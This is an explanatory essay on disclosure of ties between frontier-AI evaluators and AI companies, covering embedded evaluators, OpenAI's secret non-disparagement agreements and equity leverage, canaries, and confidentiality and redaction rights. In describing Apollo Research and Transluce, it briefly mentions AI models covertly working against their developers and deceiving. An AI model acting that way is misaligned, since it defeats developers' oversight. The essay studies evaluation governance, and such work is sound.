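# Disclosure of ties to AI companies by people who evaluate or regulate frontier AI

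## Conflicts of interest and the case for compulsory disclosure

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop these systems and test their own for safety. People at outside testing organisations, government institutes and regulators also judge the systems, as do experts who advise legislators. Many of these people once worked for the companies. Some own shares in them, and some are still bound by promises they made on leaving.

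A tie is any contract, holding or relationship that links someone who evaluates or regulates frontier AI to an AI company. Disclosing a tie means telling an audience about it, not ending it. Whether evaluators and officials should be required to disclose their ties, by law or by the terms of their work, is a narrower question than whether they are independent, and it is easier to answer with evidence.

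### Who judges frontier AI from outside

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. The nonprofit METR is one of the most prominent. On its website, METR lists pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and acknowledges that these companies gave it access to their models. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers, Transluce studies behaviours such as deception, and SecureBio focuses on biological risks. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations.

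Governments have their own bodies for testing and supervising AI, and some outside evaluators work with them. Britain has the AI Security Institute, the US standards agency NIST has convened a consortium on AI safety, and the European AI Office oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. METR, which evaluates models, belongs to the NIST consortium, works with the British institute and gives technical help to the European office. Its president, Chris Painter, also submitted written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026. An evaluator's ties to AI companies could therefore influence its advice to governments as well as its test results.

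Former company staff are common in this work because few people know how to do it, and many of those learned it inside the companies. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that AI companies and safety officials defend the arrangement by saying that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. She also reported that an Anthropic employee had just left for METR. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the arrangement, has collected more cases. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) noted that Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In a sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) pointed to Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and was then credited on a METR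 report that evaluated OpenAI, and to Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report that covered one of its models.

These conflicts of interest became more pressing in autumn 2026. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release (Apollo Research, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to taking in embedded evaluators, third-party evaluators who work inside a company with access like that of its staff. Other frontier companies made similar commitments that month (Apollo Research, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). By mid-October six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In November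 OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its own embedded assessors, but its version is more limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* warns that the evaluators' six weeks on site are not comparable to employee-level access, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) judges that the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

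In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained why it embeds evaluators. It said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so evaluators examine the material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. This is a sensible approach to a real problem, but a reader who doubts the conclusion usually cannot rerun the test and has to decide how far to trust the person who ran it.

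AI developers still select the vendors that carry out outside assessments of them, a central complaint of the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Sometimes the developers also pay the evaluators. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and has conceded that pooled or government funding would be better. By contrast, METR says it takes no funding from frontier companies, and Transluce is taking no payment for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

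### What a conflict of interest is

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a personal interest could sway a judgement someone has a duty to make for others, whether or not it does. The idea is best developed in medicine. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2009 chapter by a US Institute of Medicine committee, now online from the National Academies, distinguishes the primary interest, which the professional duty exists to serve, from secondary interests, which are anything else the person stands to gain. For an AI evaluator, the primary interest is an accurate account of what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. Secondary interests include shares, fees, a future job, a reputation and the good opinion of friends.

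Most secondary interests are legitimate. The committee explained that rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count and to regulate fairly, not because it corrupts more than ambition or friendship does. This matters for AI evaluators because many of their ties are careers and friendships.

On this definition, saying that someone has a conflict of interest is a judgement about their situation, not about them. Bak-Coleman describes an evaluator who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic while in talks with the company about a job. That evaluator had a conflict of interest even if every line of the assessment was right. People in this position often reply that they would never let it influence them. They may be right, but outsiders can rarely establish anyone's motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Another reply is "judge my work, not my finances", but most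 of the people who rely on the work cannot assess it, and those who can may not manage to until the damage is done.

Actual bias and the appearance of bias can each occur without the other. A finding is biased if the same person would have reached a different one without the tie. A tie creates the appearance of bias if a reasonable outsider who knew of it would have grounds for suspicion. Curi reported that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. None of this is evidence that the investigation was slanted, but readers would want to know about the tie. A hidden shareholding, by contrast, could bias a result without appearing to.

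Many policies distinguish "actual" from "perceived" conflicts, a practice the National Academies' committee advised against. The distinction implies that no real conflict exists until someone has given in to temptation, but by then the problem is something else, such as misconduct. It also invites accusations based only on a bad impression. Appearances still matter, because conflict-of-interest rules exist partly to sustain public confidence, and a sound finding is of little use if nobody has reason to believe it.

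Bias can also be unintended. Bak-Coleman gives a hypothetical example of intended bias, in which an evaluator receives a lucrative job offer from the company under review, worries about losing it, and decides to write a favourable report. An evaluator with unintended bias might instead give a former colleague the benefit of the doubt on an ambiguous result without noticing. The committee cited social science research suggesting that people can be influenced without being conscious of it, and that even small gifts can have an effect. Honest evaluators may not know they are biased, so asking them is close to useless. Disclosure rules therefore require evaluators to report ties, such as share ownership, which they do know about.

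The committee measured the severity of a conflict by the likelihood of undue influence and the harm that could result. Influence is more likely when the interest is valuable, when the relationship is long or close, and when the person has wide discretion. Harm is greater when the consequences spread widely and when nobody can hold the person to account. Embedded evaluation of frontier AI meets several of these conditions. The relationship is close by design, and the findings concern products with very large numbers of users. Evaluators also have wide discretion because, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it.

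### Remedies and audiences

Disclosure is the mildest available remedy, because it leaves the tie in place and relies on someone else to act on the information.

Extra review goes further by having someone without the tie check the work. Clinical trials, for instance, often have an independent board that monitors the data. The reviewers must also be free of conflicts, which is hard to arrange in a field where most people know each other.

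Recusal means taking no part in a decision or evaluation related to one's tie, though it can be partial. Bak-Coleman cites a joint rule of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology under which a guideline panel member with a relevant company tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

Release and divestment end the tie itself, but neither can undo a tie that comes from a past job or a marriage. Divestment means selling or giving up a financial interest, which a shareholder can often do alone. Release frees someone from a contractual promise and requires the company's written agreement.

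Exclusion keeps the person or organisation out of the work altogether, permanently or temporarily. Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar an organisation from serving as an embedded evaluator if a frontier company owns or governs it, if it does other significant business with such a company, or if it accepts payment contingent on its findings. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they evaluate.

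These remedies are ordered by how much each changes the situation, but a stronger remedy is not always better. Excluding everyone who ever worked at a frontier company would remove much of the available expertise. The National Academies' committee allowed for such cases in medicine, where a hospital might let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design an early trial of it if safety depended on that scientist's knowledge.

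Saying that a tie was "disclosed" also leaves out who was told. An employer that knows of a tie can assign the work to somebody else. A regulator can demand answers, compare them across organisations and keep private details confidential. Neither kind of disclosure informs a report's readers, so "all conflicts were disclosed" can be true even when the public knows nothing about them.

Evaluators may also have to disclose conflicts of interest to the company they evaluate, which has no obvious reason to worry about bias in its own favor. Under the terms of Transluce's pilot, OpenAI must approve the staff who embed there and may screen them for conflicts. The company has fair reasons to ask, because an evaluator with a stake in a rival could harm it. Anthropic, for example, invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors.

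Only public disclosure lets readers adjust for a tie themselves. It also intrudes most on privacy, especially when the tie is through a spouse or relative. The committee advised releasing no more identifiable information than the purpose requires and, for some purposes, publishing only totals.

### The argument for compulsion

The case for making people disclose has five premises, which later sections test against the evidence:

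1. Ties to AI companies can bias the people who evaluate or regulate them, or keep those people silent.
2. Outsiders cannot now see these ties.
3. An audience that learns of a tie will discount what it hears by the right amount.
4. Having to disclose leads people to shed ties or to behave better.
5. No better remedy is available at the same cost.

Ties to AI companies can silence evaluators as well as bias them. An evaluator may see a problem clearly but be under a contract that forbids mentioning it, as with the exit agreements that once barred departing OpenAI staff from criticising the company. Some ties are public, and a determined critic can piece together a career history from personal websites, but contracts are much harder to find. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers typically give evaluators access to non-public information under bespoke contracts whose terms the public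 rarely sees.

Compulsory disclosure could work by helping readers adjust sensibly for evaluators' interests or by changing how evaluators behave, and either effect alone would be enough to justify it. For example, if the rule led evaluators to sell their shares, it would be worth having even if readers ignored every declaration.

Adjusting sensibly for a disclosed tie is difficult. Suppose a tie leads an evaluator to understate a risk by an amount *b*, and a reader who learns of the tie corrects the estimate upward by *d*. The reader's remaining error is the gap between *b* and *d*, so the correction helps only if *d* is greater than zero and less than twice *b*. If the evaluator was not biased, any correction makes the reader's estimate worse. This calculation also holds only if disclosure leaves *b* unchanged, and in some laboratory experiments advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing.

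Disclosure should be compulsory because, when it is voluntary, readers cannot tell whether an evaluator who declares nothing has no ties or prefers not to mention them. Voluntary disclosure also penalises candour. METR volunteered that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quoted that admission as evidence that METR is not independent, adding that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit. An organisation that had kept quiet would have given critics less to quote. Requiring every evaluator to disclose would remove the advantage of keeping quiet, provided somebody checked the declarations.

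The premise that disclosure imposes little burden is the easiest to overlook. Disclosure seems to require only a form and a web page, and the field loses none of its experts. But a light burden doesn't justify a remedy that does nothing, and for some ties a stronger remedy may be only slightly more burdensome. If an evaluator can sell a shareholding in an afternoon, it is not obvious that the rules should let them keep and declare it instead.

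## Non-disparagement promises and company equity

An evaluator can sell publicly traded shares in an afternoon, but former OpenAI staff have usually had to wait for the company to arrange a sale. Until May 2024, OpenAI also warned departing staff that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that they had agreed to this. At least one person who signed went on to lead research at METR, which evaluates OpenAI's models.

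### What the promise forbids

A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company. It restricts more than defamation law, which generally concerns false statements, because true statements can also be disparaging. It may also forbid criticism that reveals no secrets and so wouldn't breach a confidentiality duty, such as a former employee's explanation of why they think a company's published safety report is poor.

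Terms vary, but the best-documented are in the general release that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing staff. Signatories agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise also protected OpenAI's directors, officers, investors and affiliates. It had no end date and no exception for true statements.

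Signatories could still obey the law or a court order, exercise labour rights that no contract can waive, and give information to government agencies. These exceptions did not cover a newspaper article or published evaluation that counted as disparagement, and former staff later disagreed about whether such articles and evaluations would count.

OpenAI could take a signatory to private arbitration in San Francisco, ask for an order to stop further statements, and claim uncapped damages. If it proved a breach, it could also recover its legal costs and the equity the person had kept by signing. Only OpenAI could waive the promise, so a new employer, regulator or journalist could not release a signatory from it.

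In OpenAI's standard non-disparagement agreement, the employee promised not to disparage the company, but the company made no such promise. A mutual agreement binds both sides. That is fairer to the employee but arguably worse for readers of the employee's evaluation of the company, because the evaluator has the same reason to keep quiet and also continues to benefit from the company's promise not to disparage them.

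### How OpenAI obtained the signatures

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a form of equity in a holding company. Employees earn the units as they vest over time. OpenAI's exit letter required departing employees to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. A release of claims is usually just a promise not to sue a former employer, and few people seem to have thought much about the requirement when they joined.

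The document that departing OpenAI employees received contained a promise not to sue, along with the non-disparagement and secrecy clauses, and it lapsed if the employee did not sign within seven days. In exchange, OpenAI offered only the equity that the employee already had. Most companies that want a departing employee's silence offer extra money, which the employee can turn down and be no worse off. A long-serving OpenAI employee who refused to sign could lose millions of dollars.

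The secrecy clause required signatories to keep the terms "completely confidential" forever. They could tell their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family the terms, but were liable if any of those people disclosed them.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from May 2024, traces these agreements to at least 2017. The threat to equity came later. A person who worked at OpenAI in 2017 commented that it was still a nonprofit then and had no equity to threaten. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, dated the equity provision to 2019.

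Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, so he was free to talk about the terms. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he stood to lose at nearly $2 million.

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper made OpenAI's non-disparagement terms public in Vox. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) reported that the agreement barred former staff from criticising the company for life, and that even admitting it existed was a breach. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy.

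The next day Sam Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised and said he had not known about it. Days later Gizmodo reported on leaked documents, signed by Altman and other senior executives, that put former employees' equity at risk. The signatures make it harder to accept that he didn't know, though he may have signed without reading every clause.

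On 23 May OpenAI promised former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed, in a message quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The company also told CNBC, according to Quartz, that it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". OpenAI did not say how many mutual agreements it had. Piper later named the co-founder Ilya Sutskever as one person with such an agreement, and Jacob Hilton, a former employee, guessed that the exception covered only a small group of senior people.

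OpenAI told some former staff by email that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than giving up the right to enforce it. It released others from only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses. Beth Barnes, then METR's head of research, received one of these limited releases and pointed out that its legal status was unclear, because the original agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both sides. OpenAI would probably struggle to enforce a promise that it had waived in writing, but a cautious person might not want to test this in court.

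The former employee from 2017 had been released from the promise not to criticise OpenAI, but apparently not from the promise to keep the agreement secret. Mentioning the release would have revealed that the agreement existed. The former employee spoke publicly only after asking OpenAI's HR department for permission to mention it and receiving that permission. Somebody less persistent would have stayed silent despite being free to criticise OpenAI.

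### Other companies and the law since 2024

Anthropic had used similar clauses. That summer, after the company was publicly accused of making staff sign secret non-disparagement agreements, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said it had never tied such terms to vested equity. It had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, he said, but had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

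McCandlish regretted that some past agreements had been "unclear" about whether signatories could mention them. A former employee who had left in 2022 replied that theirs explicitly forbade any mention of its existence. Anthropic then released that person from the whole agreement. The company said it would continue to honour mutual agreements, as OpenAI had.

A departing employee who refused Anthropic's terms would have lost some severance pay rather than several years' earnings, so there was much less pressure to sign. The difference matters less to an outsider judging what a former employee says about the company, because the outsider can't see a secret promise, however much the company paid for it.

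Anthropic has since put its position into its published *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company manages risks from its models. The July 2026 version rules out non-disparagement obligations that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause the company offers must allow the signatory to raise such concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. The right to disclose addresses the secrecy of the 2024 agreements, which was their worst feature. The policy still allows clauses against other kinds of criticism, and people can disagree about whether a complaint that a company rushed out a product is about safety or business. Anthropic's board can also amend the policy.

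Google DeepMind faced its own dispute in November 2026. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration among employees in London, and The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* covered the same protest. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the contracts ban criticism for life. Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, but researchers want it to change the old contracts too. Their demand is reasonable. If Google does not intend to use the clause, it loses little by deleting it, and people will be less guarded with a signed release than if they have to rely on the company's current intentions.

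Companies sometimes enforce these promises. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published a memoir in 2025 that accused the company's executives of misconduct. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) recounts that Meta successfully argued that the book violated her non-disparagement contract. Her publisher could still promote the book, but she could not. In August 2026 she asked a federal judge in California to throw out the preliminary arbitration decision, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. Meta countered that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout.

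Wynn-Williams's case undermines the argument that no company would risk the bad publicity of enforcing such a clause, although she is not an AI evaluator and a hostile memoir is an easier target than a technical report. She says the order also makes her rehearse sentences in ordinary conversation, worry about which word will bring the next legal letter, and often stop before she has said anything. Other people cannot observe this effect, and a register of lawsuits would not record it.

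Changes in the law have been modest. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced plans to let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak to anyone, even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Wynn-Williams welcomed the plan in a lecture but called for a ban that would apply to past agreements and let people inside AI companies speak, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026). Most AI researchers who think a model is dangerous are not victims of crime or harassment, so the exemption would not help them.

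In the United States, federal protection for AI whistleblowers was still only a proposal in August 2026. Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen it. They explained why existing whistleblower laws had not helped the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in June 2024. Those laws protect people who report violations of the law, and much of what the signatories feared was legal. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the group's complaints included OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements.

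### The canaries proposal

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* appeared within about a week of OpenAI releasing former staff from non-disparagement agreements. It examined who might still be bound by one and where those people now worked. Using an incomplete list of former staff, it estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Only five had publicly reported being released.

The estimate is closer to a count of former employees than a count of people who signed the agreement, because being on the list meant only that someone had once worked at OpenAI. Some people on the list left before they had any equity, and OpenAI never offered the agreement to others on the list.

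The post expressed alarm that the list included people in safety evaluation and AI policy, some of them in senior roles at government institutes and independent evaluators. It argued that the public could hardly trust anyone to evaluate or regulate AI companies if that person was legally obliged not to criticise one of them. It did not claim to know that any particular person was under such an obligation, and it invited people who were not to say so.

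Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported that they had never signed the non-disparagement agreement, and Barnes reported that OpenAI had recently released her from it. The post removed all four from its examples and added that Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger were not under the agreement. These corrections are a good reason not to treat employment at OpenAI as evidence of a secret contract.

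The idea came from "warrant canaries". A telecommunications company that receives a secret government demand for customer data may be unable to say so. Before it receives one, it can post a statement that it never has, then take the statement down if that changes. In the version for former OpenAI staff, people who were free to speak would say so, which would make everyone else's silence more noticeable. This didn't require a statement in advance.

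One commenter pointed out that warrant canaries work partly because the US government has much less power to make people say false things than to stop them from speaking. But a private contract might be able to require a false denial, although a court could refuse to enforce that requirement. If canaries became common, a company determined to hide its agreements could write new agreements to get around canaries.

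### How much the clause constrained anyone

Hilton, who had been under one of these agreements until shortly before, thought the post exaggerated the problem. People who work in policy or evaluation usually avoid disparaging particular companies anyway, because they do not want to look partisan. He doubted that many of them had felt constrained in their official duties. Some might not have noticed the clause when they signed.

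He also thought the post misread the contract. According to the post, the promise not to "interfere" with OpenAI's business relationships ruled out almost anything that might make the company less valuable, which could include supporting a regulation. Hilton thought it was meant to stop people from stealing those relationships. The post's authors, who are not lawyers, updated the post to include his objection and said they were not confident that he was wrong.

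Hilton's reading of the interference clause is the more natural one, but his argument about job duties is weaker. Evaluators may seldom need to criticise a company by name, but they do have to when a model fails a serious test, which is when the public most needs them to speak freely. Another commenter gave the example of an evaluation that is much harsher on OpenAI than on its competitors. Its first author might reasonably fear that it would count as disparagement, or that OpenAI would punish them regardless. Hilton later called his first comment unbalanced. He agreed that OpenAI should never have issued these agreements so widely or kept them secret, and that the damage was greater when the signatory was prominent and credible.

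Barnes said that when she signed the release on leaving OpenAI, she assumed it could not possibly cover true or reasonable criticism. More recently, she had received legal advice that the agreement as a whole was unlikely to be enforceable. She could not recall the threat of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. But she thought that having signed probably did have some effect, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her promises so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

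A non-disparagement clause may influence an evaluator even if no court would uphold it. Evaluators depend on companies for access, and companies give access to people who honour agreements. An evaluator who publicly tested a doubtful contract could win the legal argument and still make the next company reluctant to give them access.

Barnes said that many researchers, including herself, had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies beyond a small circle, but she mainly blamed factors other than the non-disparagement clause. Confidentiality agreements already ruled out criticism based on what people had seen inside a company, so the clause affected only criticism based on public information. Companies could also retaliate informally, for instance by becoming less keen to collaborate or by making life harder for an evaluator's colleagues. And researchers wanted people to see them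 as neutral experts, not campaigners.

Her account deserves some weight because it was candid and reflected badly on the agreement, the companies and, to some extent, herself, but it is one person's view of her own motives. Still, it shows that removing non-disparagement clauses would leave most of the pressures she described in place.

Piper said in the discussion that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had withdrawn the agreements widely. Before the releases, she had been in contact with about half a dozen former employees, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. They had nothing obvious in common that would have led the company to single them out. Many others had since confirmed that they were released too. Staff who had signed before 2019 did not always get an email, but those she knew of could get released by asking. She had not heard from anyone the company had refused,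 although people could contact her anonymously. Most former employees had chosen not to comment.

This is better evidence than a count of public statements, because it draws on people who would talk to a journalist but not speak publicly. It does not fully settle the matter, because Piper could not check every name and mutual agreements were an acknowledged exception. The post's defenders replied that a private release was not enough for people in evaluation and policy jobs. They argued that the public could not see it, and that an active promise not to criticise a leading developer would disqualify someone from most such jobs.

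### What silence reveals

A former employee's silence about whether they are bound by a secret non-disparagement agreement is stronger evidence that they are when more of the people without one say so. Imagine 200 former employees, half of whom are bound by an agreement and can't reveal it. If 20% of the other 100 say they are free, 80 stay silent, so 100 of the 180 silent people are bound. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a particular silent person was bound should raise that only to 56%. If 90% of the free people say so, only ten of them stay silent, and the chance rises to 100 in 110, or 91%.

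In general, if *p* is the initial probability that someone is under an agreement and *s* is the share of free people who say that they are free, the probability after silence is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)). The starting point matters a great deal:

| Free people who speak up | Probability after silence, starting from 50% | Probability after silence, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 5% |
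| 20% | 56% | 6% |
| 90% | 91% | 34% |

Piper's evidence bears on both the starting probability that a person is still bound and the rate at which free people say they are free. If OpenAI had released nearly everyone, the starting probability was low for any individual. If more than 500 people were free but only five had said so, the rate was about 1%, and a reader can infer almost nothing from silence. The post predicts a higher rate among people in evaluation and policy jobs, which may be right. But even if 90% of free people spoke up, a low starting probability would mean that a silent person was still more likely than not to be free.

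Compulsory disclosure would change *s*. If every evaluator has to state whether they are under a non-disparagement agreement, nearly all of those who aren't will say so, and a blank answer becomes strong evidence that the evaluator is under one.

A secrecy clause complicates disclosure because the people bound by it have promised not to reveal their agreements. OpenAI's clause allowed disclosures that the law required, but only to the extent required. On a plain reading, a statute requiring evaluators to declare their agreements would have overridden the secrecy, but a voluntary standard such as AEF-1 or a question on an employer's form would not have. This is one of the better arguments for making disclosure a legal duty and not just a professional norm.

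Even without a statute, an employer could ask candidates to certify that no agreement restricts them from criticizing an AI company. Candidates who can't certify this could decline without giving a reason, and the employer could assign them to other work. This works like a warrant canary, where a missing statement signals a restriction, but it would get many more responses because every candidate is asked. It would fail if a contract required the candidate to falsely deny being restricted.

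### Equity as a stake and as a lever

An evaluator who holds $2 million of a company's shares loses $20,000 if their report cuts the company's value by 1%. That is enough to notice, but few evaluations would have such a large effect. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI was valued at $157 billion in December 2024, and 1% of that is nearly $1.6 billion. A 0.1% drop would cost the same evaluator $2,000. Owning shares can also bias an evaluator against the company's rivals, since a damning report on a competitor may make the shares worth more.

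A company can also use equity to put pressure on holders if it controls when they can sell. Shares in a private company have no open market, so holders usually wait for a tender offer, an arranged sale in which an investor buys from staff. Goldman described one in which about 400 current and former OpenAI employees were due to sell stock to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 a share. Someone the company excludes from these sales still owns the shares but cannot turn them into money.

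Losing the right to sell puts the whole $2 million at risk, which is a hundred times the loss from a 1% fall in value. An evaluator who thinks a critical report has a 1% chance of getting them permanently barred from selling faces an expected loss of up to $20,000, on top of any loss from the report's effect on the company's value. This can deter former staff who believe the company might retaliate, even if it never threatens them.

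When one departing employee rejected OpenAI's first exit agreement and took legal advice, the company stopped talking about cancelling his equity. Instead, it warned in new documents that people who didn't sign would be ineligible for future tender offers. The holding company's rules also gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could take part. When this came out, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect that to change. The promise that OpenAI sent to former staff on 23 May was about cancelling units, so the company could keep it and still leave a critic unable to sell their equity.

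A company has less of this leverage over former staff once it goes public. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described OpenAI in August 2026 as still preparing for a stock market listing. Once its shares are publicly traded and any initial restrictions on sales have expired, former staff will no longer need the company's permission to sell. Evaluators who keep their shares will still have a financial stake in OpenAI, but they will have less excuse for keeping it.

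Barnes's experience shows how hard it was to give up equity before then. She sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to minimise any real or perceived conflict of interest with METR's work. She would have sold sooner, but she had only occasional opportunities. In the meantime, OpenAI did not let her donate the equity, put it in a donor-advised fund (an account that holds money for later gifts to charity), or give it to another employee. She could not have followed a rule requiring evaluators to divest at once. Until she could sell, she could only have declared the holding or stayed out of work on OpenAI.

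As a partial substitute, she made a legally binding pledge in September 2021 to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. If a $2 million holding fell 1% in value, a holder with an 80% pledge would personally lose $4,000 instead of $20,000, and the donations would shrink by the other $16,000. People who pledge money to causes generally care how much those causes get, so some of the incentive remains. An Anthropic employee who has pledged half of their equity to charity has acknowledged that even the pledged money is a source of bias. A pledge also does not reduce the company's leverage, because someone who cannot sell or transfer shares cannot donate them either.

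A spouse's holding can create both problems for an evaluator who owns no shares. Couples usually share their money, and in California, where OpenAI is based, pay that either spouse earns during the marriage generally belongs to both. If the spouse is a former employee waiting for a tender offer, a harsh report by the evaluator could put the sale at risk, or the couple might fear that it would. Asking evaluators only about their own shares would miss these problems.

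OpenAI's secrecy clause let signatories tell their spouses about the agreement, but made the signatories liable if a spouse told anyone else. An evaluator married to a former OpenAI employee could therefore have known that the household's equity depended on a promise not to criticise the company, but could not have disclosed this voluntarily without exposing their spouse to a claim for damages.

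## Confidentiality duties and the company's right to redact

People use the term "non-disclosure agreement", or NDA, for several very different promises. A former employee owes a company a duty to protect its private information. An outside evaluator signs an access agreement, which sets out what the company will show and what the evaluator may publish. Some contracts also contain a secrecy clause, which requires the signer to keep the agreement itself secret, as OpenAI's exit terms did until 2024. A reader who learns only that an evaluator "has an NDA" can't tell which of these promises the evaluator made.

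### Former employees, evaluators and hidden relationships

A former employee's confidentiality duty usually comes from the contract they signed on joining, and it continues after they leave. It covers things like training methods, unreleased models and security arrangements. A company could hardly let staff work on an unreleased model if they were free to take the details to a rival, and some of those details would also help someone trying to steal from the company.

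The public still loses useful information because of this duty. Suppose an engineer moves from an AI company to an evaluator and remembers an internal test on which the company's models did badly. She can't publish the result. She probably can't tell her new colleagues to ask for it either, because asking for a test by name reveals that it exists. The evaluator hired her partly for her knowledge of the company but has to do without the most useful part of it. In US law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes a narrow exception that protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected legal violation. Like other whistleblower laws, it doesn't cover dangers that are legal, and it doesn't protect someone who publishes the secret.

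An access agreement lets an evaluator see things that outsiders never see, in exchange for limits on what the evaluator can publish. Without those limits, most companies would show much less. The usual limit is a redaction right, which lets the company remove material from a report before publication. A veto over the whole report is stronger. Anthropic held both powers when three METR staff reviewed part of its August 2026 risk report, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but kept all their conclusions. Under the arrangement that Anthropic announced that October, it can no longer veto METR's findings, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Giving up a veto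 is worthwhile even if the company has never used it, because authors who know about a veto may leave out whatever they think might lead the company to use it.

A secrecy clause is harder to justify, as the FrontierMath case shows. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI released in November 2024 to test AI models. OpenAI had funded it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Neither the public nor many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems knew this. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved at most 2%. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day.

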